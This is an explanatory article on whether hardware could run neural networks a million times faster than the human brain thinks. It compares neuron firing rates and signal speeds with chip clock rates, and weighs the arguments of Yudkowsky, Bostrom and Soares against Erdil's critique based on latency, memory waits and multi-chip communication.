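# Could Hardware Run Neural Networks a Million Times Faster than Human Thought? The Physical Limits

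## Neurons, chips and the origin of the factor of a million

Electronic circuits change state far faster than nerve cells do. A nerve cell, or neuron, can send at most about a thousand pulses a second, while the circuits of an ordinary computer chip step forward about a billion times a second. The ratio is a million, and some writers conclude that a machine could think a million times faster than a person. Whether hardware could run a neural network at that pace is a question for physics and engineering. (A neural network is a program whose design loosely follows the brain's; nearly all current AI systems are of this kind.)

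The dispute is about the speed-up factor, which is the time a person needs for a piece of thinking divided by the time a machine needs for the same piece. A machine that takes one minute to do what a person does in an hour has a speed-up factor of 60. The ratio of a chip's step rate to a neuron's pulse rate compares parts, and it equals the speed-up factor only under disputed assumptions.

### How a neuron works and how fast it is

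According to Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation*, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections, and it runs on about 20 watts. Each connection is a synapse, a junction where one cell passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. That works out to an average of about 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane, which is about −70 millivolts at rest. If the inputs together lift the voltage to a threshold near −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse in which the voltage shoots up and drops back, typically within about a millisecond. Inputs that fall short of the threshold produce no spike. Each spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to synapses on other neurons, where it raises or lowers their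 voltage in turn.

After each spike, a neuron has to reset. *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication* puts the recovery at 1 to 3 milliseconds, in addition to the roughly 0.2 milliseconds the membrane takes to charge to its peak. Even with the shortest recovery, a neuron can fire at most a little over 800 times a second.

Laboratory measurements are close to this. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested slices of cortex surgically removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. They chose fast-spiking neurons, which inhibit their neighbours, and gave each one increasingly strong half-second pulses of current until its spikes shrank below a set size. Across 92 cells, the highest rate over a half-second pulse averaged 338 spikes a second. The shortest gap between two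 spikes corresponded to 453 a second on average, and to 856 in the fastest cell. The round figure of 1,000 comes from animals. Mossy fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum at the back of the brain, fire up to 1,000 times a second in mice and cats, according to *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission*. Their spikes last only a tenth of a millisecond.

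Most neurons normally fire far below such rates. In *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (2024), Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues recorded 1,854 signals, each from a single neuron or a small cluster, in 28 surgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2 spikes a second, and the middle half of the recordings lay between 0.8 and 5. A review of human recordings, *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, gives typical averages of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second for the cortex. It also cites studies that found 4 to 7, and attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers detect spikes and assign them to cells.

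The speed of a spike varies just as widely. The usual figure is 100 metres per second, which the fastest human nerve fibres reach or slightly exceed. These are thick axons with a fatty insulating sheath, and many run through the limbs. *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract* reports a median speed of 47 metres per second, with a range of 5 to 94, for the axons that lead from the main motor area of a macaque's cortex towards the spinal cord.

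Signals between regions of the human cortex travel more slowly still. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) studied 74 epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, sending a pulse through one pair of electrodes and timing the response at others. In adults, signals moved at about 3 to 6 metres per second between distant regions and 2 to 3 between neighbouring folds. These times run to the peak of the response and so include the receiving cells' reaction time, which means the axons themselves may be somewhat faster. But in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern of mostly slow connections and few fast ones in 17 patients with electrodes deeper in the brain. One hundred metres per second is therefore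 an upper limit, well above the average speed.

### Transistors, logic gates and the clock

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. NVIDIA's B200, an AI chip, contains 208 billion transistors, according to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025).

A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit that outputs 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Enough gates in the right arrangement can add, multiply and store numbers. The time a gate takes to change its output, called the gate delay, ranges from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to a few nanoseconds (billionths), depending on the manufacturing process.

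Signals take different amounts of time to pass through different chains of gates, so most chips synchronize them with a clock, a voltage that alternates between high and low at a steady rate. At each tick, storage elements record the output of the gates before them and pass it to the gates after them. The time between ticks must be long enough for the slowest chain to finish, so it spans many gate delays. The clock rate is the number of ticks per second, measured in hertz; one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion hertz.

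Clock rates rose from tens of megahertz (millions of ticks a second) in the 1970s into the gigahertz range. Perkowitz explains that they stalled at 3 to 5 GHz in the early 2000s because faster switching produced more heat than designers could easily remove. AI chips run a little slower. The H100, which came one generation before the B200, reaches 1.98 GHz, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. NVIDIA lists the general-purpose processors in its B200 server at 2.1 GHz normally and up to 4 GHz in bursts. The usual comparison uses 1 GHz, which is a low, round figure.

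Signals travel between components as electromagnetic waves guided by the wiring. In a copper wire they travel at about 150 million metres per second (15 centimetres per nanosecond), half the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Dividing one speed by the other

The factor of a million comes from two divisions, one for how often the parts can act and one for how fast signals move between them:

- 1,000,000,000 ticks per second ÷ 1,000 spikes per second = 1,000,000
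- 150,000,000 metres per second ÷ 100 metres per second = 1,500,000

Jacob Cannell sets out both ratios in the essay *Brain Efficiency* and points out that, because they are nearly equal, a signal covers about the same distance per step in either system. It travels 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain, in the millisecond between two spikes of a very fast neuron, and about as far in one tick of a chip. If chips switched faster than neurons but their signals travelled no faster, a brain-sized machine would spend most of its time waiting for signals to cross it.

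How large the ratios are depends on which neurons and which axons one picks.

| Comparison with a chip | Brain | Chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest firing known in mammals | 1,000 per second | 1 GHz | 1 million |
| Average top rate of fast-spiking human cells | 338 per second | 1 GHz | 3 million |
| Median rate in awake patients | 2 per second | 1 GHz | 500 million |
| Signals in the fastest axons | 100 m/s | 150 million m/s | 1.5 million |
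| Signals between distant regions of adult cortex | 3–6 m/s | 150 million m/s | 25–50 million |

A million is the smallest of these figures because it compares the brain's best performance with a modest clock rate. That doesn't make it a cautious estimate of the speed-up, because none of these ratios accounts for how much work a neuron does between spikes or how many clock cycles a chip would need to do the same work.

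### What an artificial network computes

Most networks that run on today's AI chips compute with numbers instead of spikes. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number learned in training that corresponds to the strength of a synapse. It then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the function. The basic operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum, is called a multiply-accumulate.

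Many such neurons, often thousands, form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other's outputs, so they can all run at the same time, but the next layer can run only after they finish.

Computing a whole layer means multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of weights, called a matrix, and chip designers have built their hardware around this operation. The B200's central operation is D = A × B + D, a multiply-accumulate on entire matrices. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's AI chip, the TPU, as essentially a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers and could perform 65,536 multiply-accumulates per tick. If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, then 700 million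 ticks a second gives the 92 trillion operations a second reported in ByteByteGo's *How Google’s Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* The same convention applies to FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, the common unit for the arithmetic power of AI hardware.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each forward pass, one run of the input through all the layers, normally produces one token. The model adds that token to the text so far and begins the next pass. A 750-word essay therefore takes about a thousand forward passes, and each must finish before the next can start.

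### Latency and throughput

"Fast" can mean low latency or high throughput. Latency is the time from the start of one computation to its result. Throughput is the total work finished per second across all computations running in parallel.

If a model needs ten seconds to write an essay, a thousand copies, each on its own hardware, can write a thousand essays in the same ten seconds. This raises throughput a thousandfold but leaves latency, the time taken to write each essay, unchanged. The speed-up factor concerns latency, which determines how soon a single long argument can be finished.

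The same gap exists inside a chip. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025) timed chains of multiply-adds in which each step needed the previous result. On both the H100 and a newer consumer card, each step took four clock cycles, or two nanoseconds at 2 GHz. The H100 has 16,896 units for this arithmetic, so it can work on thousands of independent multiply-adds at once. But a chain of a million dependent ones still takes about two milliseconds, while nearly all of those units sit idle or do other work.

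Since clock rates stalled, designers have relied heavily on this sort of parallel work for further gains. Perkowitz gives the example of a four-core processor, in which each core is a complete calculating unit. Its throughput can approach four times that of one core, but the gain disappears for tasks that can't be split up. Headline figures such as 92 trillion operations a second measure throughput, which isn't enough to determine how long one line of thought would take.

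### What a factor of a million would mean

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a machine that thought a million times faster than a human would get through a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds, and an eight-hour working day in 29 milliseconds. Waiting one second for a person to answer would be like a human waiting eleven and a half days. In a full day the machine would do some 2,700 years of thinking, which is the scale AISafety.info's *Will AI be able to think faster than humans?* describes as millennia of research in a single day.

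Well before today's AI chips existed, writers were inferring how fast a machine could think from the speed of its parts. There are three main views of this inference. Supporters, including AISafety.info, argue that physics allows a speed-up of about a million times or more, because a computer that carried out the brain's own steps on faster parts would reach the same results sooner. Some critics reply that clock rate is a poor guide to thinking speed, because one tick accomplishes very little and each step of thought may need a great many ticks in sequence. Others accept that electronics can switch a million times faster but argue that the brain is slow because speed takes energy, so a machine with as many connections could run that fast only by using enormous power and producing enormous heat. *Brain Efficiency* makes the most detailed case for this third view.

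## The view that physics allows a million-fold speed-up

The case for a million-fold speed-up is about what could be built under known physics. Most supporters picture a machine that works much like a brain. Their usual example is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's activity in enough detail to think as that brain does.

### From brain emulation to "speed superintelligence"

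Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He starts from the usual top firing rate of 1,000 spikes a second and a top signal speed along axons of 150 metres per second, about a half-millionth of the speed of light. He also compares the heat given off by each synaptic operation, about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), with the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release, which is 0.003 attojoules at room temperature.

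Yudkowsky concludes that a brain could run a million times faster than a human one without being smaller or colder, and without using quantum computing or reversible computing, which avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information.

The energy figures matter most. They differ by a factor of 5 million (15,000 divided by 0.003), so a machine working at the limit could perform a million times as many synaptic operations per second as the brain on a fifth of the power, or about 4 watts. But this assumes that each synaptic operation erases only one bit, which the chapter doesn't argue for. If an operation erases thousands of bits, or if real circuits can't get close to the limit, most of the margin disappears.

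Yudkowsky takes the term "weak superintelligence" from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. It means a mind like a human's but much faster. Vinge thought speed alone was the less important improvement, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its better-known name, speed superintelligence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that could do what a human does, but faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom considers a million-fold speed-up later in the same passage.

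Bostrom's hardware figures differ a little from Yudkowsky's. In the excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons that peak at about 200 spikes a second with a 2 GHz processor, a ratio of 10 million. He also compares axon signals at 120 metres per second with optical signals at the speed of light, a ratio of 2.5 million.

Bostrom also points out that neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. He presents this as a handicap, because many useful algorithms need long sequences, but it also makes a fast copy of the brain more plausible. At a million times human speed, a machine has one microsecond for each second of human thought. A 2 GHz chip runs 2,000 clock cycles in a microsecond, so if the thought takes 100 sequential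 steps, each step can use 20 cycles.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", that run at many different speeds, depending on how much hardware their owners pay for. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson estimates that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. The lower limit depends on the cost of processing relative to memory, because even a very slow em takes up storage.

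*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from around 2011 on the forum LessWrong, treats a neuron's maximum firing rate as a clock speed of about 1,000 ticks a second. A chip that copied the brain's architecture but ran at a billion ticks a second would then complete a second of thought in a microsecond, a million times faster than the brain. This assumes that the chip does in one tick whatever the brain does in a millisecond.

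The essay then supposes a more efficient design that needs only 100 ticks for a second's worth of human thought and runs at 100 GHz. It would finish that thought in a nanosecond, a billion times faster than a person. Light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the core of such a mind would have to fit in something like a desktop computer case. A box that small can't get rid of much heat, so the essay accepts that the circuits would have to be far more energy-efficient.

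Some enthusiasts of the time hoped to build an artificial brain from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them, much as a synapse's strength depends on its past activity. They would need about 100 trillion memristors, one per synapse. Moving information around would be harder. They estimated that about 100 gigabits pass between regions of the brain each second, so a million-fold speed-up would require 100 million gigabits a second. They guessed that the machine might draw a megawatt. A brain that ran a million times faster at its present efficiency would draw 20 megawatts, so their guess assumed that the machine would be 20 times as energy-efficient as the brain.

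### A thousand switchings for every spike

A more cautious form of the argument appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They explain the reasoning in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, and it goes as follows:

1. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second.
2. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so a transistor can switch 10 million times for every spike.
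3. Suppose it takes 1,000 switchings in series, each depending on the one before, to do the work of one spike. Then 10 million ÷ 1,000 leaves a speed-up of 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a deliberately crude model in which every neuron is either firing or silent at each moment. One set of transistors would hold the current pattern of firing, and fixed circuits would compute the next pattern from it. The device would run at the speed of its transistors, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would do what a brain does, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and a machine with fixed circuits couldn't learn.

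They allow for this by giving each neuron hundreds of transistors, enough to represent spikes of different strengths, and assuming that these transistors must change state 1,000 times in a row. This would be true if a pulse went through 999 interactions, each altering its strength, and no circuit could compute the result in fewer steps. They consider this a very generous allowance.

But it covers only passing on a spike. Before that, a neuron has to combine its inputs, and the result determines whether it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that scientists don't agree on how many transistors this would take. They say they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switchings in series, mainly because biology tends to compute in parallel, but they give no calculation to support this.

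Their result also depends on the round numbers. A rate of 100 spikes a second is low for the fastest neurons. Human fast-spiking cells averaged 338 in the laboratory, and some animal neurons reach 1,000. At 1,000 spikes a second, the same reasoning gives a speed-up of only 1,000. On the other hand, a billion switchings a second is closer to a chip's clock rate than to the speed of its gates. If one gate takes 10 picoseconds to change its output, a chain of 1,000 gates takes 10 nanoseconds. At 100 spikes a second, the gap between spikes is 10 milliseconds, so the speed-up is again a million.

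The supplement presents the argument as a lower bound on what is physically possible. It is not a prediction of how many transistors a faithful simulation of a neuron would need, or a forecast for today's AI systems. "Existing hardware" in the argument means existing transistors, not whole AI chips, which take far longer to do each useful operation, partly because they spend time fetching data.

### The dispute over what a spike does

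When the book came out, the passage was sharply criticized online, and one reader called it an egregious error. The main objection was that a spike does the work of far more than 1,000 transistor operations. A neuron has roughly 1,000 or more synapses, and each might need at least one multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors, so on this count a single spike could involve up to 20 million switchings, and one critic wouldn't rule out billions.

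Defenders replied that the argument counts only operations that must happen in series. The 20,000 transistors in a multiplier work largely at the same time, and a thousand multipliers can run side by side. The products can then be added in pairs, so 1,000 numbers become 500 sums, then 250, and after ten rounds a single total. The longest chain is therefore one multiplication and ten additions. If each takes eight ticks, a plausible figure for an ordinary processor, the chain takes 88 ticks, well within the allowance of 1,000.

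Another critic estimated that an H100 chip would need about a millisecond, or over a million clock ticks, to compute one round of spikes among 7,000 interconnected neurons. The estimate assumes that each round requires multiplying two 7,000-by-7,000 grids of numbers. A round only requires multiplying the grid of connections by a single list of 7,000 values, which takes 7,000 times less arithmetic. The estimate also depends on how many multipliers the chip has, and a machine built for speed could have more.

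At least one critic withdrew the objection after this exchange, while others still thought 1,000 operations was far too few. The remaining dispute is over how much a real neuron computes between spikes. The 88 ticks are for a neuron that only weights and sums its inputs. If a real neuron performs a long chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, it could use up the 1,000 operations. Neither side had much more than intuition about how long that chain is.

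### One multiplier for every connection

Even if the argument about serial steps is right, a fast machine could still be expensive. The brain has a separate synapse for every connection, but today's AI chips have far fewer multipliers than a large network has weights, so they reuse each multiplier for many different weights.

An engineer who works on AI chips proposed copying this feature, in a comment under Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Every weight in the network would get its own multiply-accumulate circuit. The engineer estimated the size of such a machine for a model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3:

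- An H100 rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second performs half that many multiply-accumulates, since each counts as two operations.
- At 1.755 billion ticks a second, it must contain about 564,000 multiply-accumulate units.
- 175 billion ÷ 564,000 ≈ 310,000, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

This estimate is rough. The rating applies only if the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero, and without that shortcut the estimate doubles. But much of an H100 is memory and control circuitry, and a dedicated machine might need less of these. Counting only the multipliers, at 20,000 transistors each, gives 3,500 trillion transistors, about as many as in 17,000 B200 chips.

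The engineer first put the speed-up at one to two million by comparing the H100's clock rate with a brain that steps 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. In a later comment, the engineer calculated it layer by layer. Of the 300 milliseconds a person might take to react to something, the engineer allotted 187 to processing in the brain, enough for 187 layers of neurons at one millisecond each. A machine a million times faster would have to process those layers in 187 nanoseconds, or one nanosecond per layer. If each layer takes ten clock cycles, the machine needs a clock rate of 10 GHz.

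The engineer then lowered this to 6.25 GHz, arguing that optical fibre would replace slow nerves and free nearly all of the 300 milliseconds for computing. But that counts the time the signal takes to reach the arm as thinking time, so 10 GHz is fairer. At the H100's actual clock rate, the same design would be about 175,000 times faster than the brain. Even that may be optimistic, because a layer that adds up 10,000 products in pairs needs 14 rounds of addition, and ten ticks leave little time for them.

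Erdil objected that the machine would be too big. A brain-scale network might need 10¹⁵ multipliers, one for each synapse on a high estimate. At the H100's density, they would cover nearly two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock signal could synchronize the whole area only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. Erdil added that the layers of a network have to run in order, so the machine couldn't do all its multiplications in one clock cycle anyway.

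The engineer answered that the multipliers would be spread across many chips, each of which could have its own fast clock, rather than put on one chip with a single clock. Each group of chips would compute one layer and send the results to the next group over optical links. The engineer suggested about 10,000 chips, although at the H100's density even the GPT-3 design would need 310,000.

This removes the 300,000-tick limit, but signals still have to travel between the chips, and another comment pointed out that the delay for each token would be about the same. A million-fold speed-up allows one microsecond for a second of thought. No signal could cross a machine more than a kilometre wide in that time, so chips that exchange results would have to be close together.

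Stacking the chips would help. Two square kilometres of silicon, stacked in layers a tenth of a millimetre thick, would fit into a cube about six metres wide, which light can cross in 20 nanoseconds. Erdil conceded that stacking might be feasible at low clock rates, when the chips give off little heat, but a million-fold speed-up needs high clock rates.

The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because the same silicon and power would earn more in slower systems that share their multipliers among many tasks.

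### Other ways to cut the delay

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists ten less extravagant ways to make a language model respond faster. It starts from a demonstration on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, in which a language model produced 1,500 tokens a second and finished its task in about a second and a half.

Half of the suggestions reduce the number of steps. Programming languages could be so terse that a model writes a whole program in a few tokens. A model could stop computing early on easy questions, or make several short attempts in parallel and keep the best. Developers could shorten its written reasoning, or train it to do the same reasoning in a few forward passes. They could also shrink the network by removing weights, storing them less precisely or merging layers.

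The remaining suggestions concern the hardware. Engineers could raise clock rates and improve cooling, design a chip only for language models, or build one model's weights permanently into the circuits. They could also retrain the network as a single circuit of logic gates without separate layers, which would remove some of the waiting between layers. Finally, they could switch to a different technology, such as computing with light.

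Gwern guesses that these changes together might cut the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, a gain of 150 times. No one has tested the combination, and part of the gain would come from doing less work, because a smaller network would write a shorter program. The speed-up factor measures how much faster the same piece of thinking gets done. The hardware suggestions fit that definition better, but heat is a problem. Gwern imagines chips running at 100 GHz on kilowatts of power in a pool of coolant, and they would burn out almost at once if the cooling stopped.

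## The view that clock rates say little about thinking speed

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks clock rates are the wrong thing to compare. In the January 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil accepts that a chip runs at about a billion cycles a second, while the brain's synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. But Erdil argues that a chip finishes nothing useful in one cycle, so the ratio of the two rates is a poor guide to how fast an AI system thinks. The essay covers the language models of its day and the chips that ran them, not what could be built.

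### From one tick to one token

Erdil's example is the A100, the NVIDIA chip that came before the H100. Both are GPUs, chips first developed for graphics that now do much of the world's AI computing. At the A100's top clock rate of 1.41 GHz, a tick lasts 0.7 nanoseconds. The chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them, and it keeps some of them in caches, small memories near the arithmetic circuits. Reading the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading the next takes 200 to 350.

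Because these waits add up and each new piece of work takes time to start, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication that small leaves most of the chip idle, and one big enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has about 100 layers, and Erdil counts two multiplications per layer that must run in sequence. Each layer also has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, but Erdil assumes a design that runs it alongside these multiplications. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token. A single stream of text therefore can't exceed 50 tokens a second, however many streams the chip serves at once.

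| Step on an A100 | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading the nearest cache | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Reading the second cache | 140–250 nanoseconds | 200–350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| One token | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

Later measurements agree with the cache figures. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, timed long chains of reads on several chips. On the A100, the nearest cache took about 32 ticks, the second 203 to 408, and main memory 566. The H800, a close relative of the H100, has a clock 24 percent faster than the A100's, but it needed more ticks for the same reads, 265 to 502 for the second cache and 656 for main memory. In nanoseconds,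 its second cache was no faster than the A100's and its main memory was only 7 percent faster. The higher clock rate barely shortened the wait, which is Erdil's point.

One reader of the essay replied that a single spike doesn't accomplish any useful thinking either. Erdil agreed and saw this as another reason to drop the comparison. But the ratio of the two rates would give the right speed-up if the brain and the chip needed the same number of steps to do the same thinking.

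Clock rates are a poor guide to thinking speed. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) says a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, in which time a neuron firing 1,000 times a second could fire 250 times. At 50 tokens a second, an A100 takes about 27 milliseconds to write a word, or 38 million clock cycles. Its clock runs 1.4 million times faster than the neuron fires, but it uses 150,000 times as many cycles per word as the neuron has firings, so it is about nine times faster overall. Reading is only a rough stand-in for thinking, though Erdil makes the same comparison and calls 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed".

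### How much of the delay is due to GPUs

The 100 microseconds in Erdil's calculation are due more to cost than to physics. Someone who wanted a single fast stream at any price could split each multiplication among many chips and leave most of their circuits idle. If each of the 200 multiplications took 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the limit would be about 1,100 tokens a second.

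Steinhardt had already done a similar calculation, splitting each multiplication into blocks and assigning each block to a different A100. A large model needs 500 to 2,000 of these chips. Each multiplication then takes 4 to 5 microseconds, so a model with 160 of them in a row needs about 0.7 milliseconds per token.

Under this scheme, users can trade throughput for speed. Using the chips k times less efficiently makes each stream k² times faster. Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) gives an example with k = 5, in which hardware that runs 125 copies of a model at 5 times human speed could instead run one copy at 125 times human speed, with a fifth of the total output. Steinhardt expected the trade to work for speed gains of at least 100, but it stops working once fixed delays of a microsecond or two take up most of the running time.

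Erdil later worked out where that happens. When several chips share a multiplication, they have to combine their results before the next one can start, and the more chips there are, the longer this takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, first sets out a simple version of the problem:

time per token = 8 × L × t × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)

L is the number of layers, N is the number of chips, and t is the delay for a message between two chips, about one microsecond. W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes each chip can read from memory per second. Adding chips reduces the second term of the sum but increases the first.

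Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights in 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes. A single H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it would need 42 milliseconds per token if the model fitted into its memory. Splitting the model across 26 chips gives the maximum speed of 234 tokens a second, with each token taking 2.6 milliseconds for communication and 1.6 for reading the weights. With 100 chips, the time per token rises to 6.2 milliseconds, and the speed drops to about 160 tokens a second.

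This argument is stronger than the essay's because it holds even for a user who doesn't care about cost, but it is still about GPUs. A signal travels 150 metres through copper wire in one microsecond, and neighbouring chips in a server are less than a metre apart, so nearly all of the delay comes from the circuits and software that handle the message.

Some critics of Erdil's essay made the same point about the delays inside a chip, which they attributed to general-purpose design. A GPU has to run all sorts of programs, and standard software splits a forward pass into about a hundred small programs called kernels. Normally each kernel must finish before the next can start. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* that just launching a kernel on an H100 took 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with NVIDIA's own shortcut.

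They then combined the entire forward pass of a small model, with 1.2 billion weights, into one kernel. A pass took less than a millisecond on an H100, between 1.5 and 2.5 times faster than with two popular software packages. On the newer B200 it took under 680 microseconds. About 250 of those microseconds were spent storing intermediate results and reading them back, and better software can remove only part of that delay.

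A single GPU can't generate a token in less time than it takes to read all the model's weights from memory (*AutoMegaKernel*, 2026). The AI company Cohere (2026) calculated that, at this limit, one model it tested would run at 470 tokens a second on an H100, whereas common software reached 185. Perfect software would therefore make that model about 2.5 times faster. *MPK* (2026), a system that automatically merges a model's kernels, cut delays by up to a factor of 1.7.

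Larger gains need different hardware, some of which already exists. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a Cerebras demonstration in which a model with 70 billion weights ran at 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times Erdil's limit.

Any hardware has to run the layers and tokens in order, but the matrix multiplications contain few sequential steps, as a commenter on Erdil's essay pointed out. For a layer that adds up 10,000 products, the sequential chain is one multiplication and 14 additions. At the four ticks per step that Jarmusch and colleagues measured, that chain takes 60 ticks, or 43 nanoseconds at the A100's clock rate. The smallest matrix multiplication on a real A100 takes about a hundred times as long. Two hundred of these chains in a row would take less than 9 microseconds, compared with Erdil's 20 milliseconds, although this leaves out the time to move data and to compute everything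 else in a layer.

### More circuits instead of faster ones

A related doubt arises because clock rates have stalled since the early 2000s. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a post on an online forum, reports that even a chip cooled with liquid nitrogen reached only 8.8 GHz. The post predicts that no commercial processor will exceed 50 GHz even by 2062. If that is right, new hardware would mostly add parallel circuits, so future models could be much larger than today's without thinking any faster.

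Erdil's more detailed model of GPUs shows this. The H100 can do about three times as much arithmetic per second as the A100, but the highest speed the model predicts for Llama 3 70B is only 152 tokens a second on the H100, compared with 132 on the A100 and 105 on the V100, the generation before the A100.

This is a good reason not to expect a million-fold speed-up from ordinary progress in GPUs. It doesn't affect the existing gap, since a 5 GHz chip already ticks 5 million times for every spike of a very fast neuron. Engineers can also shorten the waits without raising the clock rate. Erdil notes that Groq's chips, which can read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, typically served models two to three times faster than the quickest service using NVIDIA chips.

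Clock rate still matters for a fixed circuit design. One of Erdil's critics observed that running the same circuit at a thousandth of its clock rate makes it exactly a thousand times slower. But it is a mistake to compare two machines by clock rate when they do different amounts of work per tick.

### Total arithmetic as an alternative

Erdil proposes comparing throughput, the total arithmetic that people and machines perform. On one common estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100. Each token from a leading language model in early 2024 took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations. Erdil argues that a brain using all its arithmetic to run such a model would produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far more than the 50 that a GPU produced in a single stream. Erdil therefore saw "no meaningful sense" in which these models thought faster than people.

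In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil adds that speed means little without quality. A language model writes perhaps 20 times faster than a person types, but a computer multiplies whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than a person. If speed alone counted, a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-4. Erdil also points to chess programs on home computers, which in 1997 could match the best human players only if they had vastly more time per move, even though their chips cycled far faster than neurons fire.

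A commenter suggested getting around this problem by comparing the two on the hardest tasks that both can do. This fits the definition of the speed-up factor, and how fast a language model produces text then doesn't count as a speed-up on work it can't do.

Another critic objected to measuring brains in arithmetic operations, because a chip's rating describes work that a user can get out of it, whereas the figure for the brain is a guess about what happens inside. Even if the guess is right, another method might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Erdil replied that a network's abilities depend closely on how much computing it uses, so it still makes sense to ask how much a given ability requires today.

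The bigger problem is that throughput doesn't determine latency. A machine that runs forward passes one at a time, each taking a millisecond, has the same throughput as one that runs a thousand at once in a second. But the first machine finishes a long argument a thousand times sooner, because each pass in the argument depends on the one before.

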